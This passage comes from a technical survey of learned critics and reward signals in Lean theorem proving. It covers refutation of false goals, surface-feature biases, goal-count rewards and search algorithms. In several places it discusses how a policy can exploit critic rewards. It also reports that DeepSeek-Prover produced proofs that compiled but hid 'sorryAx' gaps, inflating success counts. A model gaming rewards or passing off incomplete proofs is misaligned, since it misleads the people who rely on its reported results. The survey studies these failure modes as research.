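| 12 TPU-hours | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Labelling every number theory problem still unsolved after two minutes as unprovable would have been wrong at least 60% of the time, because the system later proved that share of them. For combinatorics, the figure is at least 10%. The combinatorics labels may be no more accurate, since the remaining problems may also be provable with more compute. These figures are for whole competition problems, and a search tree full of careless tactics probably contains many more false goals.

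Treating every failure as a lack of effort can be just as wasteful. *AI4SLT* (2026) used an AI agent to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, and reports that three false statements in its library survived several rounds of the agent's own review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing increasingly drastic restructurings. A human found the problem by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement itself when a gap persists.

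A goal can also be unprovable without being false. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) describes Atelier B, a tool for proving software correct, and sorts the obligations its automatic prover leaves open into three groups. Some are valid but the prover missed the proof, some are unprovable because the prover's rule database is incomplete, and some are unprovable because the user made a mistake. Training a critic on one prover's failures mixes these groups. If the prover later gains a new tactic, goals in the second group may become easy to prove, while those in the third remain unprovable.

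### Three ways to refute a goal

Testing small values is the method that takes the least computation. After `clear h`, a program that tests n = 0 refutes the goal immediately. But testing can miss a false goal whose first counterexample is large. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but equals 41² at n = 40. Testing also works poorly when few values satisfy the hypotheses, and it cannot cover all real numbers or all functions.

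Dedicated tools have better ways of finding counterexamples. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two of them to filter proof states in Isabelle, another proof assistant, while proving theorems about the seL4 operating system kernel. QuickCheck tests the executable parts of a state on random values. Nitpick translates the state into a search for a finite model, a small world in which the hypotheses hold and the goal fails. The prover discarded any state for which either tool found a counterexample and ranked the rest by the policy's probabilities. It used no learned critic and gave no reward for reaching good states.

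For one theorem about signed machine arithmetic, the policy proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, so about 2,500 states in this one search were false. That theorem was unusual. The average was 1.3 counterexamples per theorem and 11.1 among searches that found any, which implies that only about 12% of searches found one. He and colleagues report that the filter saved effort on dead ends but did not directly raise the success rate. They don't explain why, but the ranking may already have put most false states so low that the search would rarely have explored them.

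The tools also revealed a flaw in the benchmark. Of the 241 theorems that the prover failed to prove, 23 had a search state with a counterexample. He and colleagues attribute this to extracting goals from the original proof scripts, which typically dropped an essential assumption, much as `clear h` does. A bad tactic could also produce a counterexample at a later state, so one found there doesn't by itself show that the original theorem was false.

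A search over finite models cannot refute a false goal that holds in every finite model. Suppose the goal is to prove that every injective function from a set to itself is surjective. This is true for finite sets but false for the natural numbers, since n ↦ n + 1 is injective and never reaches 0. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which describes using an AI agent to try to refute statements before anyone relies on them, states that "failure to find a counterexample is not evidence of truth". That may be too strong as a claim about probability, since passing many good tests makes a goal more likely to be true, but it is the right rule for labels that are meant to be certain.

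A counterexample must also satisfy every hypothesis. If `clear h` leaves `3 * n > 5` in place, n = 0 is not a counterexample because it violates that hypothesis. Some recent theorem-proving systems built on language-model agents enforce this. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a reviewing model must label a state "unprovable" or "hard" when it requests to abandon it. An "unprovable" label requires counterexamples, and the system refuses the request if they do not refute the goal. *Maestro* (2026) describes a stricter judge, which accepts a falsification only if Lean compiles a proof of the negation or a faithful counterexample. The judge can also reject a proposed counterexample by showing that the context implies the fact it violates, and it may return an inconclusive verdict.

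The third method is to prove the negation, which the kernel can check like any other proof. The negation has to cover the whole state. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) does this for statements that its prover could not solve, and it moves the variables and hypotheses inside the negation. After `clear h`, the correct statement is

```
theorem refuted : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 > n
```

and n = 0 proves it. Negating only the goal line would give `n : ℕ ⊢ ¬ n ^ 2 > n`, which is itself false at n = 2. The same care is necessary for a state with several goals that share an undecided value, such as the earlier pair x > 2 and x < 2, where a refutation has to show that no x satisfies both.

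This method can refute goals that testing cannot, but it needs a second proof search, and if that search also fails, the state remains undecided. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a prompt that lets a proving agent switch to a disproof only if it has a counterexample that Lean can check or a rigorous proof of the negation. The prompt describes "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy.

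A careful team would therefore label each state as proved, refuted or undecided. A refuted state can be given a target of 0 for any policy and budget. An undecided state can count as a failed attempt if the critic is trained to predict V, but not if it is trained to predict provability. If undecided states were left out, most of the false goals in the training data would come from arithmetic and very few from areas such as real analysis, because refutations are easiest to find for statements about small numbers and finite objects.

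### What AlphaProof did with false statements

AlphaProof trained on problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and some translations were bound to be false. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that the system trained by proving or disproving millions of problems. Hubert and colleagues list a disprove rate of 50% for the main training phase, which presumably means that half of the attempts were to prove the negation, a large share to use for establishing which statements are false.

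AlphaProof removed a statement from training if it was disproved, but did not treat a failed search as a refutation. When choosing the next problem, it gave a weight of 1 to problems marked as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to fully proved ones and 0 to disproved ones, so undecided statements kept returning. Each failure also multiplied the search budget by 1.17, so a problem needed 27 failures to reach the cap.

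But the disproofs probably didn't teach AlphaProof's critic to recognize false goals. The critic learned to predict the number of steps left in finished proofs, and a disproof is a finished proof of the negated statement. All the states in a disproof are provable, so the false statement gave the critic no training state with a bad score. AlphaProof also disproved whole problems, not the many false goals that a poorly chosen tactic can create inside a true problem.

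### Can a critic recognize a hopeless goal?

*VERITAS* is the most direct test so far, although its critic guided search and compute allocation but did not supply a training reward. The critic is a general-purpose language model, prompted without special training. Acharya and colleagues ran the system on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean, once with Claude Haiku 5.5 in every role and once with GPT-6 Luna.

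The prover first sampled five complete proofs of each theorem. If all five failed, it tried low-compute repairs. The critic was then given the statement, the failed attempts and Lean's error messages. It estimated the probability that further search would succeed and classified whether the theorem was false as stated. Theorems with an estimate below 0.1 got two rounds of search instead of ten.

| Critic's estimate | Later solved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Later solved, GPT-6 Luna |
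|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 (9%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 (85%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |

The critic clearly separates theorems that the prover will probably solve from those it probably won't. Its estimates between 0.3 and 0.6 are too low, since the search succeeded on 82% of those theorems. Above 0.6, the search still failed on 2 of 13 theorems and 4 of 18.

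The lowest row is harder to interpret because the low estimates also caused the smaller budget. Acharya and colleagues respond that other proving methods spent their full budget on the same theorems and solved at most two of them. When they removed the critic, the system solved one more theorem with Haiku, which is within the variation between runs, and five more with Luna. If all five of Luna's extra theorems came from the low-rated group, the prover could have solved about 6 of those 29 with the full budget, or 21% instead of 3%. The critic would still have been informative, but less so than it appears from the table.

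It marked 9 theorems as false with Haiku and 12 with Luna. The prover later proved one of these 21 and Lean accepted the proof, so that mark was certainly a mistake. The other 20 are unconfirmed, because Acharya and colleagues report no counterexamples or proofs of the negations. They do note that several miniF2F statements are known to be false or trivial as formalized, so some of the marks are probably right. The error rate is at least 1 in 21 and could be much higher.

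These figures are for whole theorems, and the critic had five failed attempts as evidence. A critic that rewards each tactic would have to judge a state as soon as the policy reaches it, usually without such evidence. *VERITAS* also uses its critic on intermediate states. The critic is prompted to estimate the probability of finishing the proof in a few more steps, giving 0 to a false goal and a low value to a goal no simpler than the original theorem. The search drops states that score below 0.05. The instruction on false goals is aimed at the mistake in `clear h`, but Acharya and colleagues do not report how often the state scores were right, so it is unclear whether the critic would detect a single missing hypothesis.

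## Testing whether the critic reads surface features

A critic that overrates the state after `exfalso` may have learned that a short goal usually means a nearly finished proof. That rule works on finished proofs, where every state is provable and the last goals tend to be short. Goal length is a surface feature, meaning that a program can read it off the displayed state without doing any mathematics. Other surface features are the number of goals, the number of hypotheses, similarity to familiar goals and depth in the proof. A policy can change all of these without getting closer to a proof, so a critic that relies on them is a poor source of rewards.

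### How well surface features predict progress

*GamePad* (Huang, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2018) tested this for Coq, using 83,478 proof states from 1,602 lemmas in a human-written formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups. The models had to predict whether a state was close to the end of its proof (fewer than 5 steps), at a medium distance (6 to 19) or far away (more than 20). A support vector machine, a simple classifier, saw only the size of the context, the size of the goal, the number of hypotheses and an edit distance that measures how closely a hypothesis resembles other text in the state. Two neural networks read the whole state.

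| Model | Accuracy, full terms | Accuracy, implicit arguments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest class | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Surface features only | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Neural network (GRU) | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Neural network (TreeLSTM) | 68.4% | 66.3% |

Predictions from the four surface features beat guessing by about 4 points, and the neural networks beat guessing by 12 to 15. So the networks learned something beyond these features, although a stronger model might have predicted better from the same features. The data contain no dead ends, so the result doesn't show how any of these models would score the state after `exfalso`. Huang and colleagues tested only the predictions and did not use them in search or as rewards.

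*MPS-Prover* (Liang, Song et al., 2025) uses surface features to select states in a Lean proof search. In each round, the search keeps up to four states. A learned critic picks the state with the smallest predicted distance to a proof. Three hand-written rules each pick one: the state with the fewest occurrences of the word `case` in its display, the state with the shortest display, and the state produced by the tactic with the highest preset score. With all four selection methods, the prover solved 177 of the 244 miniF2F test theorems. Replacing the shortest-display rule with a random choice reduced this to 172, replacing the `case` rule reduced it to 173, and replacing the critic reduced it to 164.

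The drop of 13 suggests that the critic contributed something the three rules did not. It is probably the closest thing to a comparison between a learned critic and surface features in a Lean search. The drops of 4 and 5 are small enough to be chance, since Liang and colleagues report only one total for each variant. Keeping four states also limits the damage from a bad rule. On the running theorem, the display has 27 characters at the start, 23 after `exfalso` and 17 after `clear h`, so the shortest-display rule would choose `clear h` over `exfalso`, though both lead to unprovable states.

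### How each feature can mislead

Suppose the running theorem also asks for a proof that n + 1 > n, so the goal is `n ^ 2 > n ∧ n + 1 > n`. The tactic `constructor` splits this goal into two, one for each half of the conjunction. The split is safe because the conjunction follows from the hypotheses exactly when both halves do, and it helps because `nlinarith` proves comparisons, not conjunctions. Now suppose the goal is `n ^ 2 > n ∨ n = 0` instead. The tactic `right` leaves only the short goal `n = 0`, which is false because n is at least 2. A critic that prefers fewer and shorter goals would wrongly rate `constructor` as a setback and `right` as progress.

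The length of the goal is especially misleading when the goal is `False`. A standard proof by contradiction assumes the negation of the goal and then derives `False`. In Lean, `by_contra hc` does this:

```
n : ℕ
h : n ≥ 2
hc : ¬n ^ 2 > n
⊢ False
```

This state is still provable, because `hc` is the negated goal that `nlinarith` would have assumed by itself. `exfalso` leaves the same state without `hc`, and that state is unprovable. In finished proofs, the goal `False` appears only when the hypotheses contradict one another, often just before the end, so a critic trained on them could learn to favor `False` whatever the hypotheses are. Liang and colleagues report that their critic sometimes led the search into unprovable states, and give misapplied proof by contradiction as an example.

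The number of hypotheses can be misleading in both directions. Late states often have more hypotheses, since tactics such as `intro` and `have` add them, but a policy can also add the useless fact `k : n = n` any number of times. According to Wang and colleagues, the search in Reap discards a new state if its displayed text matches an earlier state on the same path. A useless hypothesis changes the text, so the new state would get past this check. A critic that prefers fewer hypotheses would instead favour `clear h`, which removes a hypothesis.

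A familiar shape is weak evidence that a goal is true. `nlinarith` can prove 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0, whose left side is never below 45 for real x. Changing 90 to 40 makes the inequality false, since the left side is then −5 at x = 3/2. Similarity between a hypothesis and the goal, which the edit distance in *GamePad* is probably meant to detect, is also weak evidence. Given the hypothesis `a ≤ b`, the goal `a ≤ b` takes one tactic, but `b ≤ a` doesn't follow, even though it uses the same symbols.

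Depth predicts the remaining work well if most training proofs have similar lengths. If they all took about ten tactics, a state reached after eight would usually be about two from the end. A critic that reads the earlier tactics, as one version of *LeanProgress* does, can count them. A critic that reads only the state may still partly infer depth, because Lean labels goals from nested case splits with tags such as `case inr.inl`. But depth increases with every tactic a policy applies, whether or not the tactic advances the proof.

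The number of tactics also depends on how the policy writes them. The conjunction above takes three tactics if the policy splits it and proves each half separately, but `constructor <;> nlinarith` does the same in one. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led their prover to write proofs with fewer search decisions, each containing more operations and calls to automated solvers. A critic trained on the older style could therefore overestimate the remaining steps in the newer one, although the mathematics is the same.

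### Linked and deferred goals

Counting goals assumes that each goal can be proved separately, and some goals depend on each other. Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Nazrin*, a prover that uses a small fixed set of Lean tactics, discuss goals linked by a value that the proof has not yet chosen. To prove that some natural number is at least 2, for example, a prover can split the problem into two goals:

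- find a number `?x : ℕ`
- prove `?x ≥ 2`

The prover can close the first goal with any number. If it chooses 0, the remaining goal is 0 ≥ 2, which is false. It can also prove the second goal first by reflexivity, the rule that every number is at least itself. This forces `?x` to be 2 and closes both goals with one tactic. Both moves reduce the number of open goals, but the proof can't be finished after choosing 0.

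For such cases, Aniva and colleagues propose a different count called the cross-section, which is the number of goals linked to a given goal and its ancestors. Two independent goals have a cross-section of 1, while the two goals above have a cross-section of 2. They regard a lower value as generally better, which makes the cross-section more informative than a plain goal count, but its value is the same whether or not a suitable `?x` exists.

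A search program can keep the number of goals out of the critic's input by splitting each state into independent goals and scoring them one at a time. *LeanTree* (2025), which introduces a tool for this kind of search in Lean, argues that this makes the critic's task easier. *NanoProof* (2026), an open Lean prover, also treats the goals left by a tactic as separate states, and its critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof for each one. Splitting is safe only for independent goals, so Wang and colleagues keep goals together if they contain undecided values. Their critic therefore still receives several goals at once when goals are linked, which is also when the goal count is least reliable.

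Sometimes the display omits an obligation altogether. The tactic `eapply` applies a fact and does not list a separate goal for a value that appears in another goal:

```
example (h : ∀ x : ℕ, x = x → True) : True := by
  eapply h
  rfl
```

After `eapply h`, Lean displays the single goal `?x = ?x`. The tactic `rfl` proves it without assigning a number to `?x`. Lean then displays no goals but rejects the proof because `?x` still has no value.

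Search programs have to guard against proofs that only appear finished. Wang and colleagues warn that a theorem their search marks as solved may not be fully proved, since a tactic can defer an obligation. They therefore replay the chosen tactics from the start and check the result with Lean. Liang and colleagues also recheck the complete proof script, because the interface that runs their tactics one at a time occasionally accepts an erroneous step. A program that rewards an empty goal list as a finished proof would reward these errors unless it waited for this check.

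### The goal-count reward in Leanabell-Prover-V2

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* shows what happened when a team used a surface feature as a reward. The rule was hand-written and involved no learned critic. The prover writes whole proofs, and Lean then reports the goals before and after each tactic. Each tactic gets the value

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

The table applies this formula to the moves above.

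| Move | Goals before and after | Value | Can the proof still be finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nlinarith` on the running theorem | 1 → 0 | 1 | It is finished |
| `clear h` | 1 → 1 | 0 | No |
| `exfalso` | 1 → 1 | 0 | No |
| `constructor` on the conjunction | 1 → 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Proving the first half of the conjunction | 2 → 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Choosing 0 for `?x` | 2 → 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Proving `?x ≥ 2` by reflexivity | 2 → 0 | 1 | It is finished |

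The formula gives the useful split the same value as `clear h` and `exfalso`, and it gives the fatal choice of 0 the same value as proving half of the conjunction. However, the team added the bonus only if the whole proof succeeded, so no policy could earn anything by choosing 0 and then failing. This restriction also removes most of the bonus's potential benefit. An attempt that proves nine goals out of ten earns the same as one that proves none, so the bonus can only help the policy choose between successful proofs.

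The paper gives no rule for combining the values of a proof's tactics into one reward. A prover that proves the running theorem directly gets a single value of 1. Suppose it first proves an unnecessary lemma with `have k : n * n ≥ 2 * n := by nlinarith`. The `have` gets 0, the tactic inside it gets 1 because Lean displays only the lemma's goal there, and the final `nlinarith` gets 1. The sum is 2 and the average is 0.67. If the prover instead states the lemma as a separate goal and then proves it, the values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the sum is 1.5 and the average is 0.5. Summing therefore rewards the unnecessary lemma and averaging penalizes it, and both make the reward depend on how the proof is laid out.

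The team tried this bonus and two others, one at a time, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The automation bonus gave each tactic a preset value for how much work it does. The table shows the share of miniF2F test theorems that each version solved with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Reward | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Plus a bonus based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |
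| Plus the automation bonus | 68.0% |
| Plus the goal-count bonus | 67.2% |

The goal-count bonus lowered the score by 1.2 points, or about three theorems out of 244. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs of these versions, so the difference may be noise. The experiment also couldn't show much about sparse rewards, since the team trained only on theorems that the model had already solved in one to four of eight attempts.

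One possible reason for a real loss is that the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same theorem. Suppose a success earns 1 plus the average value of its tactics, and a failure earns 0. Out of 24 attempts, 18 prove the theorem directly and earn 2, 4 use the nested lemma and earn 1.67, and 2 fail. The average is 1.78, so training would discourage the four correct proofs that use the nested lemma. With a plain reward for success, the average would be 0.92 and every correct proof would be above it.

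### Testing the critic with pairs of states

A direct test changes how a state is displayed but keeps its mathematics the same. On the running theorem, a tester could rename `n` to `m` throughout, or write the goal as `n < n ^ 2`, which is how Lean defines `n ^ 2 > n`. Adding the useless hypothesis `k : n = n` is a slightly larger change, as is `revert h`, which moves the hypothesis into the goal and leaves `n ≥ 2 → n ^ 2 > n`. That state is one tactic further from a proof, because `intro h` undoes the change.

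All of these states are provable, so a critic that predicts provability should score them alike. A critic that predicts V, the current policy's chance of success, may correctly score them differently, because the policy reads the same text and may do worse on an unfamiliar display, as QEDCartographer's did after `intros`. Testing such a critic therefore requires running the policy from both states and checking whether the difference in scores matches the difference in success rates. Consistently higher scores for states with extra hypotheses would be more worrying than random differences, because training can exploit a consistent error.

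Huang and colleagues' neural networks represent each variable introduced inside a formula by a fresh random vector, so its name carries no information. They also compared the same data displayed with and without implicit arguments, the details that Coq can fill in by itself. Removing these arguments reduced the average context from about 4,000 nodes to about 1,000, while the GRU's accuracy rose by 0.4 points and the TreeLSTM's fell by 2.1. But they trained separate models for the two displays, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single critic would give the same state similar scores in both displays.

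The reverse test uses states that look alike but differ in provability.

| Provable state | Unprovable state | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| `h : n ≥ 2 ⊢ n ^ 2 > n` | `h : n ≥ 1 ⊢ n ^ 2 > n` | n = 1 |
| `⊢ 20 * x ^ 2 - 60 * x + 90 ≥ 0` | `⊢ 20 * x ^ 2 - 60 * x + 40 ≥ 0` | x = 3/2 |
| `h : a ≤ b ⊢ a ≤ b` | `h : a ≤ b ⊢ b ≤ a` | a = 0, b = 1 |
| the running theorem after `by_contra hc` | the running theorem after `exfalso` | n = 2 |

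Each pair needs a proof of one state and a refutation of the other, both checked by Lean. The test measures how often the critic gives the provable state the better score. In the first three pairs, the two states have the same length and the same number of goals and hypotheses, so a critic that reads only these features can do no better than 50%. In the last pair, the unprovable state is shorter, so a critic that prefers short states gets it wrong. A fair test set would also include pairs where the provable state is shorter. With 100 pairs, a guessing critic would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small test sets can detect only large differences.

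A critic can rank states correctly and still be a bad source of rewards. If it scores the provable state 0.72 and the unprovable one 0.70, search will try the provable state first, but a policy rewarded for increases in score would get almost as much reward for reaching the unprovable one. The tester should therefore report the scores of the unprovable states as well as the ranking.

There appears to be no published test of a formal prover's critic on pairs of either kind. *VERITAS* came close by comparing its critic's estimates with later success, but it did not match its theorems for appearance.

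### A counts-only baseline, and accuracy within one theorem

The baseline in *GamePad* is easy to repeat for any critic. The tester trains a small model on the same labels but gives it only the number of goals, the number of hypotheses, the length of the goal and the depth. If the full critic is no more accurate than this model, there is no evidence that it uses the mathematical content. If it is more accurate, the tester can check whether its advantage holds on the states where the two models disagree most, especially short unprovable ones. *LeanProgress* compared versions of its critic with and without the earlier tactics but apparently had no counts-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy came from surface features.

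A critic can also achieve high accuracy by recognizing which theorems are easy. Suppose one theorem has states with 1, 2 and 3 steps remaining, and another has states with 21, 22 and 23. A critic that predicts 2 for every state of the first theorem and 22 for every state of the second is wrong by only 0.67 steps on average, and its predictions correlate with the true counts at 0.997. But it can't rank states of the same theorem, as search requires. If changes in its score were used as rewards, every tactic that left the proof unfinished would get the same reward.

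*GamePad* and *LeanProgress* both put all of a theorem's states in the same data split, so their critics could not score well by memorizing a proof from training. Huang and colleagues point out that splitting by state would inflate the results, because states from the same proof are not independent. But both papers pool states from many theorems when reporting accuracy, so neither figure separates ranking states within a theorem from recognizing easy theorems. The three classes in *GamePad* are also so broad that neighbouring states of a proof usually have the same label.

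A test within one theorem would take states at the same depth in a single search tree, so that the critic could not rely on depth or the theorem's difficulty, and compare the critic's ranking with the policy's success rate from each state. The tree should include both failed and successful branches. QEDCartographer's test without backtracking is the closest published example, because its critic had to choose between alternative tactics for the same goal at every step. The critic did better than the tactic predictor's probabilities, so it could rank states within a theorem to some extent, but the test did not check whether surface features would have done as well.

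## Using the critic to rank states in proof search

When a critic ranks states in a proof search, overrating a state wastes some compute but doesn't affect the policy's weights or which proofs the kernel accepts. The amount wasted depends on the search algorithm.

### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list of states that it has not yet expanded. In HunyuanProver, Li and colleagues repeat these steps for up to 800 rounds or until a proof is complete:

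1. Take the state with the highest critic score off the list.
2. Sample eight tactics for it from the policy.
3. Run each tactic in Lean, and drop any that fail or that lead to a state whose text matches an earlier one.
4. Score the new states with the critic and add them to the list.

Suppose that on the running theorem the policy misses `nlinarith` at first but proposes `exfalso`, `clear h` and the useful lemma `have k : n * n ≥ 2 * n`. The first two lead to unprovable states, but suppose the critic scores the three new states 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in that order. The search then expands the `exfalso` state first. If every state below the two unprovable ones scores under 0.6, the search uses two rounds to expand those two states and expands the lemma state in the third.

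The same errors can also use up the whole search budget. Every state directly below `exfalso` still has the goal `False`, and if that goal caused the critic's error, those states may also score 0.75. The policy can keep producing new ones by adding useless hypotheses, since each changes the text of the state. The search then never returns to the lemma. Li and colleagues mention this weakness, noting that best-first search visits each state once, with a fixed number of tactic samples, and relies only on the critic's score.

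### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) reserves some of its budget for states with low scores. For example, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) presents a search built around existing Lean provers. The nodes of its search tree are steps of a proof plan in ordinary language, not Lean proof states. Each iteration has four stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest selection score (given below) until you reach a node without children.
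2. **Expansion.** Ask a language model for four possible next steps, which become the node's children.
3. **Evaluation.** Give each child a reward between 0 and 2. Half of the range comes from a critic, a language model that rates the step, and half is the share of complete Lean proofs written from this plan that compile.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the reward to the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

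The selection score of a node n is

Q(n) + √2 × √( ln N(parent) / N(n) )

where Q is the node's average reward so far and N counts visits. The second term is large for nodes that the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks with each visit.

Suppose the branch below `exfalso` returned a reward of 0.8 on every visit and the branch with the lemma returned 0.6. MCTS would make about 70 of its first 100 visits to `exfalso` and 30 to the lemma, whereas best-first search with the same scores might never try the lemma. MCTS therefore limits the effect of a persistent error, but it still visits the wrong branch most often. That branch's average reward falls only if later rewards are lower, and if those rewards come from the same critic, they may contain the same error.

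HunyuanProver's version of MCTS can sample more tactics from a state it has already expanded. It allows more samples for a state if the critic's score for that state differs greatly from the score of one of its descendants. A large difference may mean the search has found something important, but a scoring error on a single descendant has the same effect.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

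Even a critic that is right on average overrates the states that a search selects. Suppose every state on the list is equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The state with the highest score is then the one with the most favorable error. The table shows the average size of that error and how often a state that really is one unit better than all the others would get the top score.

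| States to choose from | Average error of the top-scored state, all states equal | Chance that a state one unit better gets the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 76% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 34% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2% |

Ranking a longer list of states gives the search more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to encounter a large error in the critic's scores. HunyuanProver's search can generate up to 6,400 states per theorem, although failed and duplicate tactics must reduce that number considerably.

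Picking the highest-scoring state is still useful because states differ in quality. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the top state out of 100 scores about 3.6 units above average, and half of that lead reflects higher true value. Errors within a search tree are also correlated. States below the same bad tactic look alike, so the critic tends to overrate them together, which is how a search gets stuck below `exfalso`.

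Averaging ratings reduces only random errors. Bodla and Yang ask their critic for five ratings of each step and use the mean. If the errors in the five ratings were independent, this would cut the expected error of the highest-rated of 100 from 2.5 units to 1.1. But if the critic overrates short goals every time, the mean will overrate them too.

### How much the critics helped

Wu and colleagues trained the critic in InternLM2.5-StepProver on two kinds of comparison. In the first, they paired two states on the path to a finished proof and labeled the later one as better. In the second, they paired a state on the path with a sibling that had not led to a proof, and labeled the state on the path as better. Siblings are states reached from the same parent. The sibling pairs give the critic examples of dead ends, although some of those siblings may have been provable.

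The table shows the share of miniF2F test theorems proved with a given number of search passes. In the right-hand column, half of the passes follow the critic and half follow the policy's probabilities.

| Search passes | All passes follow the policy's probabilities | Half of the passes follow the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

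Without the critic, going from 64 to 256 passes added only 0.2 points, so the critic found proofs that more of the same search would rarely have found. The gap is much larger than the variation between runs, which Wu and colleagues report as about a point or less. On the validation theorems, however, the critic added only 0.1 points at 4 passes and 4.5 points at 256. The experiment doesn't show how well the critic works by itself, because some of the gain may come from using two different rankings, which cover more theorems than one ranking used twice.

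HunyuanProver compares three ways to score states. Policy confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in the tactic that produced the state, and it needs no extra training. The other two are critics, one trained on +1 and −1 labels (the success model) and one trained on remaining steps (the distance critic). The distance critic predicts a number by choosing half of the range, then a quarter, and so on until one number is left. Li and colleagues argue that the early choices are easier to get right than an exact count. Errors in those choices also distort the ranking most, because a state that the critic places in the wrong half moves ahead of every state in the other half.

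The table gives the number of the 244 miniF2F test theorems that three successive versions of the prover solved.

| Prover version | Best-first, policy confidence | Best-first, distance critic | MCTS, success model |
|---|---|---|---|
| v12 | 149 | not tested | 152 |
| v14 | 153 | 160 | 162 |
| v16 | 158 | 167 | not tested |

With the same search algorithm, the distance critic added 7 theorems in one version and 9 in the other, which is reasonable evidence that it ranks states better than the policy's confidence does. It also took more steps on some of the easiest theorems. The success model ran only with MCTS, not best-first search, so the right-hand column could reflect a better critic, a better search or both. Li and colleagues left separating these effects to future work because of limited computing resources.

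Both of these critics scored Lean proof states. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) instead trained a critic to score failed whole proofs together with Lean's error messages. At each step, their search either writes a new proof from scratch or repairs an earlier failure, with probabilities set by the critic's scores. The critic learned to score later attempts in a successful chain of repairs above earlier ones. It also learned to score starting again above repairing an attempt that never led to a proof, which gives it a reference point for hopeless attempts.

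This search picks each attempt with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. If 100 attempts deserve equal scores but one is scored 2.5 too high, the search picks that one 11% of the time. A search that always took the highest score would pick only that attempt until its score changed or a new attempt scored higher.

The table compares the critic with picking attempts at random, using the same trained provers. Each cell is the number of problems solved.

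| Benchmark and attempts per problem | 8B prover, random | 8B prover, critic | 32B prover, random | 32B prover, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test (244 problems), 64 | 198 | 200 | 206 | 212 |
| ProofNet (371), 64 | 58 | 57 | 88 | 90 |
| MathOlympiadBench (360), 64 | 31 | 31 | 109 | 124 |
| PutnamBench (660), 64 | 17 | 20 | 63 | 63 |
| PutnamBench (660), 256 | 21 | 25 | 104 | 110 |

The critic clearly helped the larger prover on MathOlympiadBench, but most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. On PutnamBench, learning to repair proofs helped more than the critic did. The original 32B prover solved 32 problems with 64 independent attempts. After training on repairs, it solved 63, whether or not a critic chose what to repair.

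Bodla and Yang tested the critic's score as the only reward. The table gives the share of miniF2F test theorems solved, averaged over five runs.

| Prover and attempts per theorem | Independent attempts, no search | MCTS, critic's score only | MCTS, critic's score plus compile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 64 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
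| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 32 | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 64 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

With only the critic's score, the search did worse than no search in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Adding the share of Lean proof attempts that compile gave the best result each time, but it is unclear why. If each attempt is at the whole theorem, as the description suggests, the share stays at 0 until one succeeds and the theorem is solved. Until then, the two versions of the search would rank nodes identically, so the gap may come from some other difference between them.

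The choice of critic also matters. With Goedel-Prover writing the plans and proofs at 32 attempts, the system solved 84.2% of the theorems when Goedel-Prover was also the critic, 86.1% with DeepSeek-Prover as the critic and 82.7% with Kimina-Prover. This 3.4-point range is wider than the search's 1.8-point advantage over independent attempts. A different model may help because it catches errors that the generator misses, but that doesn't explain why the result was worse with Kimina-Prover.

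The same experiments show that a proof accepted by the kernel can still be incomplete. Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof with `sorry`, and records the gap as an assumption called `sorryAx`. The kernel accepts proofs that depend on this assumption, though Lean normally warns the user. DeepSeek-Prover sometimes wrote proofs that compiled without a visible `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`. Bodla and Yang had Lean list the assumptions behind every compiled proof. On PutnamBench at 128 attempts, this check reduced the MCTS total from 44 to 25 and the total for independent attempts from 18 to 10. They found no proofs with this hidden gap from the other two provers, and do not attribute the higher number under MCTS to the search. However, a fake success raises the reward of its branch, which would draw the search back there.

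### When open goals look too good

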